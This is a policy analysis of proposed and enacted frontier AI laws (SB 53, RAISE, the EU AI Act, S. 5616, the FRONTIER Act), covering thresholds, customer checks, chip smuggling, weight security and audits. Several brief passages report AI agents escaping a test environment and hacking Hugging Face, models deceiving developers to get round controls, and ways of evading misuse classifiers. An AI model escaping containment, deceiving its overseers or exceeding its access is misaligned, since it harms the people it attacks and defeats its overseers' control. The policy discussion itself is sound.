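A revenue test identifies companies that can afford to comply. It is easy to check from a company's accounts, but revenue gives almost no indication of danger. Closely following the state laws, the June draft combined this test with the compute threshold and put its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Unlike those laws, it also exempted companies earning $50 million or less from even the basic duties, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The July bill changed both tests.

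| Tier | June discussion draft | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $50 million in the previous year | Model above 10^26 operations |
| Large | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years |
| Very large | No such tier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |

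Under the June draft, a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but had no product to sell could have trained a frontier model without any obligations. A LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, calls this the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder whose start-up was in that position. The July bill partly closes the loophole by requiring such a company to publish a report when it releases a model and to tell officials about serious incidents.

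But the two higher tiers still require revenue as well as spending. A company that spent $10 billion on AI and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety plan or hire an auditor. If it kept its model for internal use, it would have to file little more than incident reports. This omission is serious because breakouts have happened during testing, before any sale. Congress could fix it by letting spending alone put a company in a higher tier.

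A fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Critics of California's law call this a regulatory cliff, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. Using several tiers makes each increase in obligations smaller. Both House texts also count the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large group cannot avoid the rules by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

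### Testing what a model can do

Tests of dangerous abilities measure the danger more directly than compute or revenue does. They would flag a small distilled model that was good at hacking but not a large one that was bad at it. Some tests would have to be secret, as the National Nuclear Security Administration's already are, because a detailed test of weapons knowledge would help an attacker. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to train its model to do well on the test without making it less dangerous. Federal practice has already moved this way, with the National Security Agency taking a role in designating models.

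However, a classified test works badly as the only way to define who is covered. A company would not know whether the law applied until it had trained the model, which would be too late to meet any duties during training. It could not easily challenge a result that it was not allowed to see, and outsiders could not tell whether officials were treating rival companies alike. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that one proposal leaves CAISI to develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be measuring. Such definitions can take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled.

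The best arrangement is probably to select models first by compute and then by tests, as Weil and colleagues propose. Models above a fairly low compute threshold could face only a notice requirement and a short official test, and the expensive duties would then apply to those that did well on the test. The European Union's AI Act already works in a similar way. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but a developer may argue that its model does not, and the European Commission can designate a model trained with less compute because of its abilities.

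A lower threshold would cover more companies, including some whose models turn out to be harmless. Weil and colleagues suggest lifting the obligations on a model that has been in use for months without adding to a particular risk. That would limit the number of covered models, though a few months without an incident are weak evidence about rare attacks.

### Chinese and open-weight models

None of these definitions helps much if the attacker can use a model that American law does not reach. The best Chinese open-weight models trail closed ones by only four to seven months on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests. Critics conclude that strict American rules would burden American companies but only briefly delay an attacker who is willing to wait.

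Congress can write a definition that includes foreign developers, but the law would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or property in the United States. S. 5616 covered any sufficiently large model that people in the United States could use, and it treated publishing the weights as a release. A Chinese company might therefore have had to submit its results to American officials before posting a model online. If it ignored this requirement, it would have faced fines of up to $1 million a day, and anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

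Supporters of oversight reply that even a short lead gives defenders time to prepare, though it helps software makers more than vaccine developers. The lead also depends on foreign developers not stealing the weights of American models or distilling the models through ordinary customer accounts.

Congress can also regulate access within the United States. Few people own the hardware to run the largest open-weight models, so many rely on hosting companies, some of them American. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that California's SB 53 and New York's law put duties only on developers, whereas an earlier California bill, SB 1047, also covered companies that supply computing. A similar duty on hosts could stop them from serving a foreign model that had failed a test. This would hinder a lone attacker in the United States much more than a foreign intelligence service, which can run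 the model on its own machines.

Rules based on users' nationality can cut off people they don't apply to. The June directive against Fable 5 applied only to foreign users, but Anthropic shut out everyone to be sure of complying, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

Officials can test a published model without anyone's permission. The June House draft would have directed CAISI to assess foreign competitors' AI systems and the security weaknesses that come with adopting them. Such tests cannot stop a release, but officials can use the results to warn defenders about capabilities attackers will soon have.

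The remaining reply is that governments can agree on limits. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

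So far the talks have done nothing to restrict open-weight releases. By both sides' accounts, they have been more about human control and military decisions than terrorists' access to models. A narrower agreement on terrorists' access is conceivable, since a pandemic would also harm China and Chinese companies run much of the same software as American ones. China's regulators already decide which models companies may offer to the public, so they have some of the means to enforce an agreement. A promise not to publish certain weights would also be unusually easy to verify, because other countries could see if the weights were published. Neither government is likely to promise not to use AI for spying, which would be nearly impossible to verify.

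### Judging an open release by its marginal risk

American companies publish weights too, and lawmakers have to decide how to treat these releases. Most proposals are based on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess it. The assessor names a specific threat, then asks how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The assessor next looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties.

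As with uplift, the result can depend on the baseline. Suppose that out of 1,000 attempts at some attack, 10 would succeed with search engines and textbooks, 14 with the best open-weight model already available, and 15 with a new model. The new model adds five successes compared with search engines and textbooks, but only one compared with the existing open-weight model.

The July FRONTIER Act is unclear about whether the baseline should include existing open models. It counts help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", which suggests including them. But its exemption for public information applies only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests excluding them. An American developer could cite the first phrase to argue that a Chinese release had already made the same help public, and an official could cite the second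 to reject that argument. Congress would do well to settle this in the text, because the dispute will recur whenever a strong foreign model appears.

Assessors must also decide which version of the model to test. MIRI argues that they should treat an open-weight model as if it had no safety training, because retraining can easily undo it. For misuse, this is clearly right. The FRONTIER Act goes some way towards this by treating the release of weights as a change that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk, even if the model has been on sale for months.

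Weil and colleagues would generally exempt open models. Officials could restrict them only after showing that they materially raised the marginal risk in a specific category, that milder measures would not be enough and that the restriction was narrow. Weil and colleagues considered the open models of early 2025 clearly beneficial on balance, and a presumption against restricting those models was sensible. The presumption is harder to defend for a model that can find and exploit flaws as Mythos did, because a developer cannot recall published weights if evidence of the risk emerges after release. A short test before release would preserve most of the benefits of openness and delay the developer by a few weeks.

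The harm from releasing a model also depends on how soon a foreign rival could match it. If a Chinese company is likely to publish an equally capable model six months later, an American release mainly brings the danger forward by six months. That is less harmful than releasing a model nobody else could match, but it still does real harm if hospitals and software makers needed those months to prepare.

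## Keeping computing power, models and model weights from hostile users

An attacker who wants a frontier model can train one, use someone else's or steal the weights. Controls on chips and cloud computing mainly target states, which can afford to train their own models. Terrorists and lone attackers can't, so checks on a model's users matter more against them.

### Checking who buys computing power

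The U.S. Senate bill S. 5616 would have given officials a year to write a know-your-customer standard for two kinds of business. One was sellers of advanced chips subject to export controls. The other was cloud companies that rent out processors, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. When dealing with a foreign customer, they would have had to record:

- the customer's name
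- its internet address, where there was one (the bill did not ask for a street address)
- the place where the customer would use the product
- its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it

They would also have had to keep these records, protect personal data and report customers or transactions that might threaten national security.

The standard applied only to foreign customers. The bill treated anyone physically in the United States as American, along with any company organised under American law, whoever owned it. A foreign intelligence service could therefore have avoided the checks by setting up a company in Delaware. The owners of such a company have since become harder to find, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from a federal duty to report who owns them.

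S. 5616 also set up a register of large data centres. The owner of any site with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations a second would have had to report it. Real training runs often achieve around 40% of the maximum, so such a site would need about a month to reach the bill's compute threshold:

10^20 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

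Roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10^20 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. The bill did not specify which precision to use, and at 8-bit precision the same chips work about twice as fast, so 50,000 would be enough. A site with half the threshold capacity would have stayed off the register and could still have trained a covered model in 58 days.

The register would have listed only each site's location and its owner's name. Officials could have used it to plan inspections, but not to find out who was renting the machines or what the renters were training.

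The Commerce Department had already proposed a more detailed rule for cloud companies on 29 January 2024. It was based on a 2021 order against malicious hacking and on Biden's Executive Order 14110, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) explains. Providers would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with hacking.

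Lawyers for technology companies objected to the draft rule's cost and breadth. Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the draft covered proxy services and the systems that look up website addresses, neither of which can be used to train a model.

The rule was still only a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. By then Trump had revoked one of the two orders behind it. Microsoft was still asking for such a legal duty in December 2026, which suggests that nothing equivalent has taken effect.

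### What the smuggling cases show

Export controls on chips have given officials some experience with buyers who hide their identities. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but in January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved license applications for some of these chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

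EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions of 14 people. In one case, the buyer was a Tampa estate agency that, according to prosecutors, had never completed a property deal. In another, the shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, where exports did not then require a licence, and the paperwork looked valid when the goods left the United States.

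The largest deception allegedly involved servers made by Super Micro, an American manufacturer. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at a buyer's site in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say these were dummies and the real servers had already gone to China. They also cite a recording from that December of a broker and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection. The broker has pleaded guilty, and a Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

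On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese executive to the case, alleging that he conspired to divert servers for a company called Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026)). He allegedly placed orders through companies he owned to hide the real buyers, some of whom had ties to the Chinese military (The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026)).

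If each of the 2,107 servers held eight chips as fast as an H100, they could perform 10^26 operations in just under six months. That is slow for a leading American company, but fast enough for a state that wanted its own model.

S. 5616's customer standard would not have applied to the sale to the Tampa company, because the buyer was American. Checking the first buyer also does nothing about later sales. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, reports that in each of four cases the chips were bought legally from American suppliers and diverted later in the supply chain. Sellers would need to keep checking after delivery, and to test servers as well as count them. An inspector who tried to run a calculation on a dummy server would have recognised it at once. The Chip Security Act, a bill from 2025, would go further and require exported chips to have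 a means of verifying their location.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. This should make it harder for hostile users to get chips through Southeast Asia. But a front company with an American office might still qualify for the exception, depending on how closely officials check who controls it.

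The cases cannot show what share of smuggling the authorities catch, but they suggest that renting out computing power is easier to police than selling chips. A cloud company can cut off a customer the same day it discovers a false identity, whereas nobody can recall a chip from China. American lawmakers now worry that Chinese companies may rent computing power in the United States when they cannot import it, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026).

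### Vetting and watching a model's users

S. 5616 did not require identity checks on people who only used a finished model, so developers have set their own rules. Since April 2025, for example, OpenAI has asked organisations for a government identity document before letting them use some of its models through its programming interface. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by groups based in countries it does not serve, including China.

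Developers often combine these checks with different levels of access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes how most customers get a model with its full safeguards, while a vetted vaccine researcher might get a version that discusses pathogens more freely. A developer may verify the researcher's identity, review the intended use and require good account security. It can also release a new model in stages, starting with a small, closely monitored group.

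Once a customer has access, automated classifiers check for dangerous requests and answers. The developer can block an answer, end the session, pass the conversation to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, contact the police. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that an attacker may get past some classifiers by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or spreading it across several accounts.

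Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose a service has a billion users and one in a million is planning an attack. A classifier that flags 99% of the attackers and only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 990 attackers and about a million innocent people. Fewer than one in a thousand flagged users would be planning an attack. A developer could not sensibly ban them all or report them all to the police, so it needs human reviewers and further evidence, such as signs of a false identity.

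Resellers are another weakness. OpenAI does not sell directly to customers in China, but ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was on track to spend $1 billion a year with Microsoft, mostly on OpenAI's models, according to *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* (Constantin, 2026). Microsoft knew who its customer was, so the example shows that an identity check achieves little unless the seller also has a rule about whom to refuse. That rule has to bind resellers too.

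In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), Microsoft asks governments to expand customer checks at several points, including cloud providers and model developers. The checks would identify anyone seeking frontier-scale computing power or special access to high-risk abilities, establish who ultimately controlled that access, and monitor for signs of evasion or serious misuse. Countries would agree on common minimum standards so that attackers could not pick the country with the weakest rules. According to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), the checks are modelled on anti-money-laundering law and would also cover intermediaries.

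Because the checks depend on risk, most customers would presumably notice little. This improves on S. 5616, which would have covered a foreign bakery renting storage for its website. The checks would also cover American front companies, which the bill exempted, if providers actually trace who controls each one.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has argued that checks by cloud companies would also give some protection against misuse of open-weight models. This would be difficult because a few servers can run a strong open-weight model, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. A check triggered by the amount of computing would therefore miss most people who misuse open-weight models. To catch them, a cloud company would have to examine what its customers run, and many businesses pay it to keep that private.

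### The objections to customer checks

The most obvious objection to identity checks and monitoring is privacy. Identity checks create a store of documents that hackers may steal, and monitoring lets a company's staff read conversations about illness, legal trouble or trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that users who handle classified or sensitive information might need access without detailed monitoring. But some of these users may also have a less restricted version of the model, and the developer would find it hard to notice if an attacker took over such an account.

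Checks can also shut out legitimate researchers. A biologist at a famous university can prove who she is and why she needs the model, but an independent security researcher or a scientist at a small institute in Kenya may have just as good a reason and no credentials that an American company recognises. Defenders with the least help from elsewhere could then get the weakest tools. A public body could reduce the problem by vetting researchers once for all developers and hearing appeals from those it rejects.

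Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, sees Microsoft's proposals as a way to make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. Microsoft says that the rules should not burden smaller companies and that large providers should share their screening tools. But exempting small providers would be risky because hostile customers would go to them.

Front companies set up by determined states are the hardest hostile users to keep out. Banks have not solved the similar problem of shell companies, which criminals still use to move money even though American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year.

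Evading customer checks through a front company takes time and money, leaves records for prosecutors and creates chances for mistakes. These obstacles help only modestly against a major intelligence service. The checks are more valuable against terrorists and lone attackers, who rarely have the means to build a convincing false business. Checking only customers who want access to dangerous abilities would keep most of that benefit and spare almost everyone else the checks.

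### Copying a model through its answers

The best evidence of how well these controls work against organised groups comes from attempts to copy models by distillation. The copier needs only a large number of the original model's answers, not its weights, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using the outputs of its Claude models to train their own. It said they had conducted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An ordinary programmer could easily reach the average of about 670 exchanges per account, so checking accounts one at a time would probably not have exposed the campaigns. Anthropic said it had connected the accounts through shared payment methods, internet addresses and similar patterns of requests.

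OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek. The developers have a stake in these claims because they compete with the Chinese companies, and Anthropic has long supported strict chip controls. They have not shown how much the copying helped. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges, and its published research contains advances of its own. The evidence that Chinese companies gained forbidden access on a large scale is therefore stronger than the evidence that they owe their success to it.

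By July 2026 the Trump administration was considering how to respond. Loupia (2026) reports in *Microsoft défend l'IA open-weight au moment où Washington envisage de nouvelles restrictions* that about thirty technology companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, signed an open letter against general restrictions on open-weight models. The letter distinguished distillation, which developers also use routinely on their own models, from the plundering of someone else's technology. A ban on distillation would be too broad. It would be much narrower to ban the use of false accounts to get round a developer's restrictions, though such a ban would be hard to enforce in China. In practice the main defence is for developers to share information about suspicious accounts, since a group that one company bans can try another.

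### Why stolen weights are worse

Most safeguards against misuse run on the developer's servers. A state that stole the weights could run the model on its own machines, where the developer could not screen its requests or close its account. It could also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer could not recall the copy and might never learn that it existed. The state would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than for training, so export controls would be only a partial obstacle. The theft could also happen months before release, when the developer has not yet begun checking customers.

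Model weight files are small enough to move easily. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Copying them over a connection of one gigabit a second would take about four and a half hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits a second, copying them would take more than 18 days, and security staff would have a much better chance of noticing.

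Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND set out five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level should be enough to stop a particular kind of attacker, whom they describe by approximate budget and number of staff.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 and a few days |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
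| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | About ten people, up to $1 million and several months |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operation | About 100 people, up to $10 million and a year |
| 5 | A top state's highest-priority operation | About 1,000 people, up to $1 billion and several years |

The measures become more intrusive at each level. A developer can begin by keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer employees access to them. At level 5, the top level, it would need to isolate the machines from outside networks, vet staff much as an intelligence agency does and distrust even its hardware suppliers. Nevo and colleagues judged this level "currently not possible" and thought developers would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it.

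S. 5616 would have required developers to protect model weights and other sensitive information to standards chosen by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, working with the NSA and others. Developers would have had to report on how they met the standards, and officials could have set up ways to check. Developers that failed to comply would have faced the bill's daily fine.

The bill did not say which attackers the standards had to stop, and unlike its other standards, these had no deadline. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, requires companies that sign it to name the attackers their security is meant to withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The security duty in S. 5616, like its review, arguably did not cover models that a company kept for internal use, although one of those might be what a foreign government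 most wanted.

### What developers claim, and what better security would cost

Developers say fairly little about how well they protect their weights, which is partly sensible. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing traffic and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. It aimed them mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which roughly matches RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to set the security it recommends for dangerous abilities. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes security measures among its responses to high-risk models. None of the three companies claims in these statements that it could stop a major state's best effort to steal its weights.

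No state theft of a leading developer's unreleased weights seems to have become public, but two other incidents suggest how one could happen. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a copy online. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems for the benefit of China. He had copied more than a thousand files over about a year. An employee who could do that undetected might have been able to take weights as well.

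Stronger security would cost little compared with what these companies spend on computing. Suppose protection against a major state cost the leading developers a combined $500 million more a year. That spending would pay for itself if it cut the annual probability of an attack that kills 100,000 people, as in the earlier example, by 0.035 percentage points, or about 1 in 2,800.

Slower research could cost much more. Engineers work faster when they can experiment freely with a model, and isolating machines makes tasks such as fixing errors and serving customers harder. Strict vetting would also exclude some of the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend heavily. If the resulting delays to useful products cost $10 billion a year, the required cut in probability would rise to more than 0.7 percentage points.

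Stealing a model gains a state less if it could soon get an equally good one elsewhere. The best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so stealing an ordinary released model may save a state little time. An unreleased model that can find weaknesses in widely used cryptography is far more valuable, because a few months of secret use could expose information that stays sensitive for decades.

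Requiring level 5 for every frontier model would therefore be excessive, as well as impossible for now. A law could reasonably require level 3 from every frontier developer immediately and level 4 within a few years, and reserve level 5 for the few models whose theft would do exceptional damage. The developers of those models would need government help to vet staff and detect foreign spies. KBY Technologies reports that Smith has suggested the largest training systems could be housed in a national laboratory. That would probably make theft harder, but it would also give whoever controls the government easy access to the most powerful models.

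## Requiring disclosure and outside audits

A duty to protect model weights or test for dangerous abilities achieves little if outsiders cannot tell whether a company is fulfilling it. Disclosure laws are meant to fix that. Under these laws, a developer can release a model without anyone's permission, but it must publish a safety plan, follow it, report serious incidents and, in some versions, let outsiders check its work.

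Supporters call this approach "trust but verify", after *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned when he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. They reason that developers know far more about their models than officials do, so companies should have to disclose their methods before officials try to write detailed rules. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

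### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The company must publish a report on each new model, covering its abilities, limitations and intended uses. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety plan, follow it, and include the results of their risk assessments in each report. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a system card counts as the report if it contains the required information, so most leading developers have little extra to write.

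The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a large company's failure to follow its own plan. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026).

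SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk much as the federal bills do, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law covers "expert-level" help with a CBRN weapon but, like the June House draft, has a gap for cyberattacks that a person directs.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California and New York both considered compulsory outside checks and then dropped them. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires companies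 to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. CSIS reports that a similar requirement in New York met fierce opposition. Illinois made outside checks compulsory in its law, SB 315.

### What the first year of SB 53 showed

SB 53's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) described hundreds of agents working together to get round security controls. California officials said the hack fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047.

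The hack fell below the threshold because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to stolen model weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until it caused death or injury. This is a serious mistake in a law meant partly to address national security.

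In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call the law a critical first step. They see it mainly as a way to collect evidence while nobody knows which stricter rules would work. They note that in the year after it passed, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, so risks that had been hypothetical became documented. But they want California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and to build up its own capacity to evaluate models. One of the writers has since joined the state office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

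The public cannot yet judge how much evidence the law has produced, because California's first annual summary of incident reports is not due until 2027 and will give only anonymous totals. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly summaries could become a formality, since companies must file them even when nothing has changed. They will be useful only if the state has staff who can read them critically and follow up.

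SB 53 is also weak on misuse. A company that discovers a terrorist group has spent weeks asking its model about pathogens need not tell the state unless mass casualties follow. The Chinese-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 would probably not have been reportable either, because nobody stole the weights, the attackers directed the model, and the damage fell well short of $1 billion. Officials learned of it because Anthropic chose to tell them. Requiring companies to report serious attempts at misuse by states and terrorists, even unsuccessful ones, would fill this gap better than shortening the reporting deadline.

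California has begun to reconsider its approach. In September Newsom ordered a review, and on 18 November the state published recommendations that would largely replace company-written standards with state ones. Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would have to report more kinds of incident (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). On the first day of the new session in December, legislators introduced bills on independent oversight of frontier developers.

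### The European rules

CSIS notes that the European Union's AI Act covers more models and a wider range of risks and harms than any American state law. Its main duties apply to developers of models that pose systemic risk, which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, secure their models and report serious incidents without undue delay.

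A code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. It lists four risks that companies must always assess: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights
- ten days for a death
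- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

The code also generally calls for companies to use independent outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when no qualified evaluator is available. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does.

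Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer still needs no approval to release a model in Europe, but the Commission can withdraw it afterwards, which California cannot do under SB 53.

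### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, took most of its disclosure duties from California. It added compulsory audits by independent verification organizations, which CAISI would license. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), these organizations would have audited each large developer twice a year and whenever CAISI's director asked. They could have referred violations to federal and state attorneys general, and would have had to if a catastrophe was imminent. The disclosure and audit duties would have expired after three years.

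The FRONTIER Act of July would make the duties permanent and create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the system. Every large developer would hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own plan. Very large developers, the bill's top tier, would also hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether the plan and the safeguards were good enough.

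| Law or bill | Deadline for incident reports | Outside checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Optional | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Optional | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | 2 to 15 days | Generally expected | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| June House draft | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Twice a year | $1 million a day |
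| July FRONTIER Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Yearly audit, plus an assessment at least every six months for very large developers | $1 million per violation per day |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about ten minutes of revenue. A year-long violation of the FRONTIER Act could cost the company $365 million, or 0.7% of revenue, while the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. The state penalties are probably too small to matter to the largest companies, which may care more about the publicity.

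The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident is much better than California's. It has four parts:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
3. loss of control of the model
4. a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

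Stolen weights and loss of control are reportable even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face hack would almost certainly have qualified. The cases in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems because of a configuration error are less clear, since the models were doing roughly what testers had asked and the bill does not define loss of control. Like California's definition, the bill's is weak on misuse, because it would not cover a spying campaign that a foreign government ran through ordinary customer accounts unless the campaign caused a catastrophe.

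A verification organization would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any weakness, and the organization would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the correction was enough. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order.

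Except in such an emergency, the bill does not require a developer to follow the recommendations. A company could receive a damning assessment, publish it with permitted redactions, reply that it disagreed, and carry on as before. Publicity and the threat of lawsuits might change its mind, but the Under Secretary could not fine it for having poor safeguards.

The standard for an acceptable model is also surprisingly loose. According to the bill text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier break-even example, an attack that killed 100,000 people was a loss of $1.42 trillion. A model expected to bring $10 billion of benefits would then pass even with a 0.7% chance of causing such an attack:

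$10 billion ÷ $1.42 trillion ≈ 0.7%

Few people would accept that chance from a single product, and the people who benefit may not be the people at risk. The bill does not specify how to value deaths, so verification organizations could reach very different conclusions about the same model. Capping the risk regardless of the benefits would prevent the worst of these results.

Trahan's later revision resembles the July text on the two points that Hashim and colleagues describe. It sets no binding federal safety standards but would let the government block a dangerous model.

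### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, proposed making outside checks voluntary and rewarding companies for accepting them. Government would license private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers. A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it broke the standards or behaved recklessly, and government could withdraw the licence of a certifier that ignored violations.

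This arrangement has an advantage over a fixed statute because private bodies could update their standards in weeks and compete to find methods that work. It also gives up less deterrence in the worst cases than it seems to, because no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic. The threat of lawsuits could therefore never fully deter carelessness, and a good standard might do more to prevent it.

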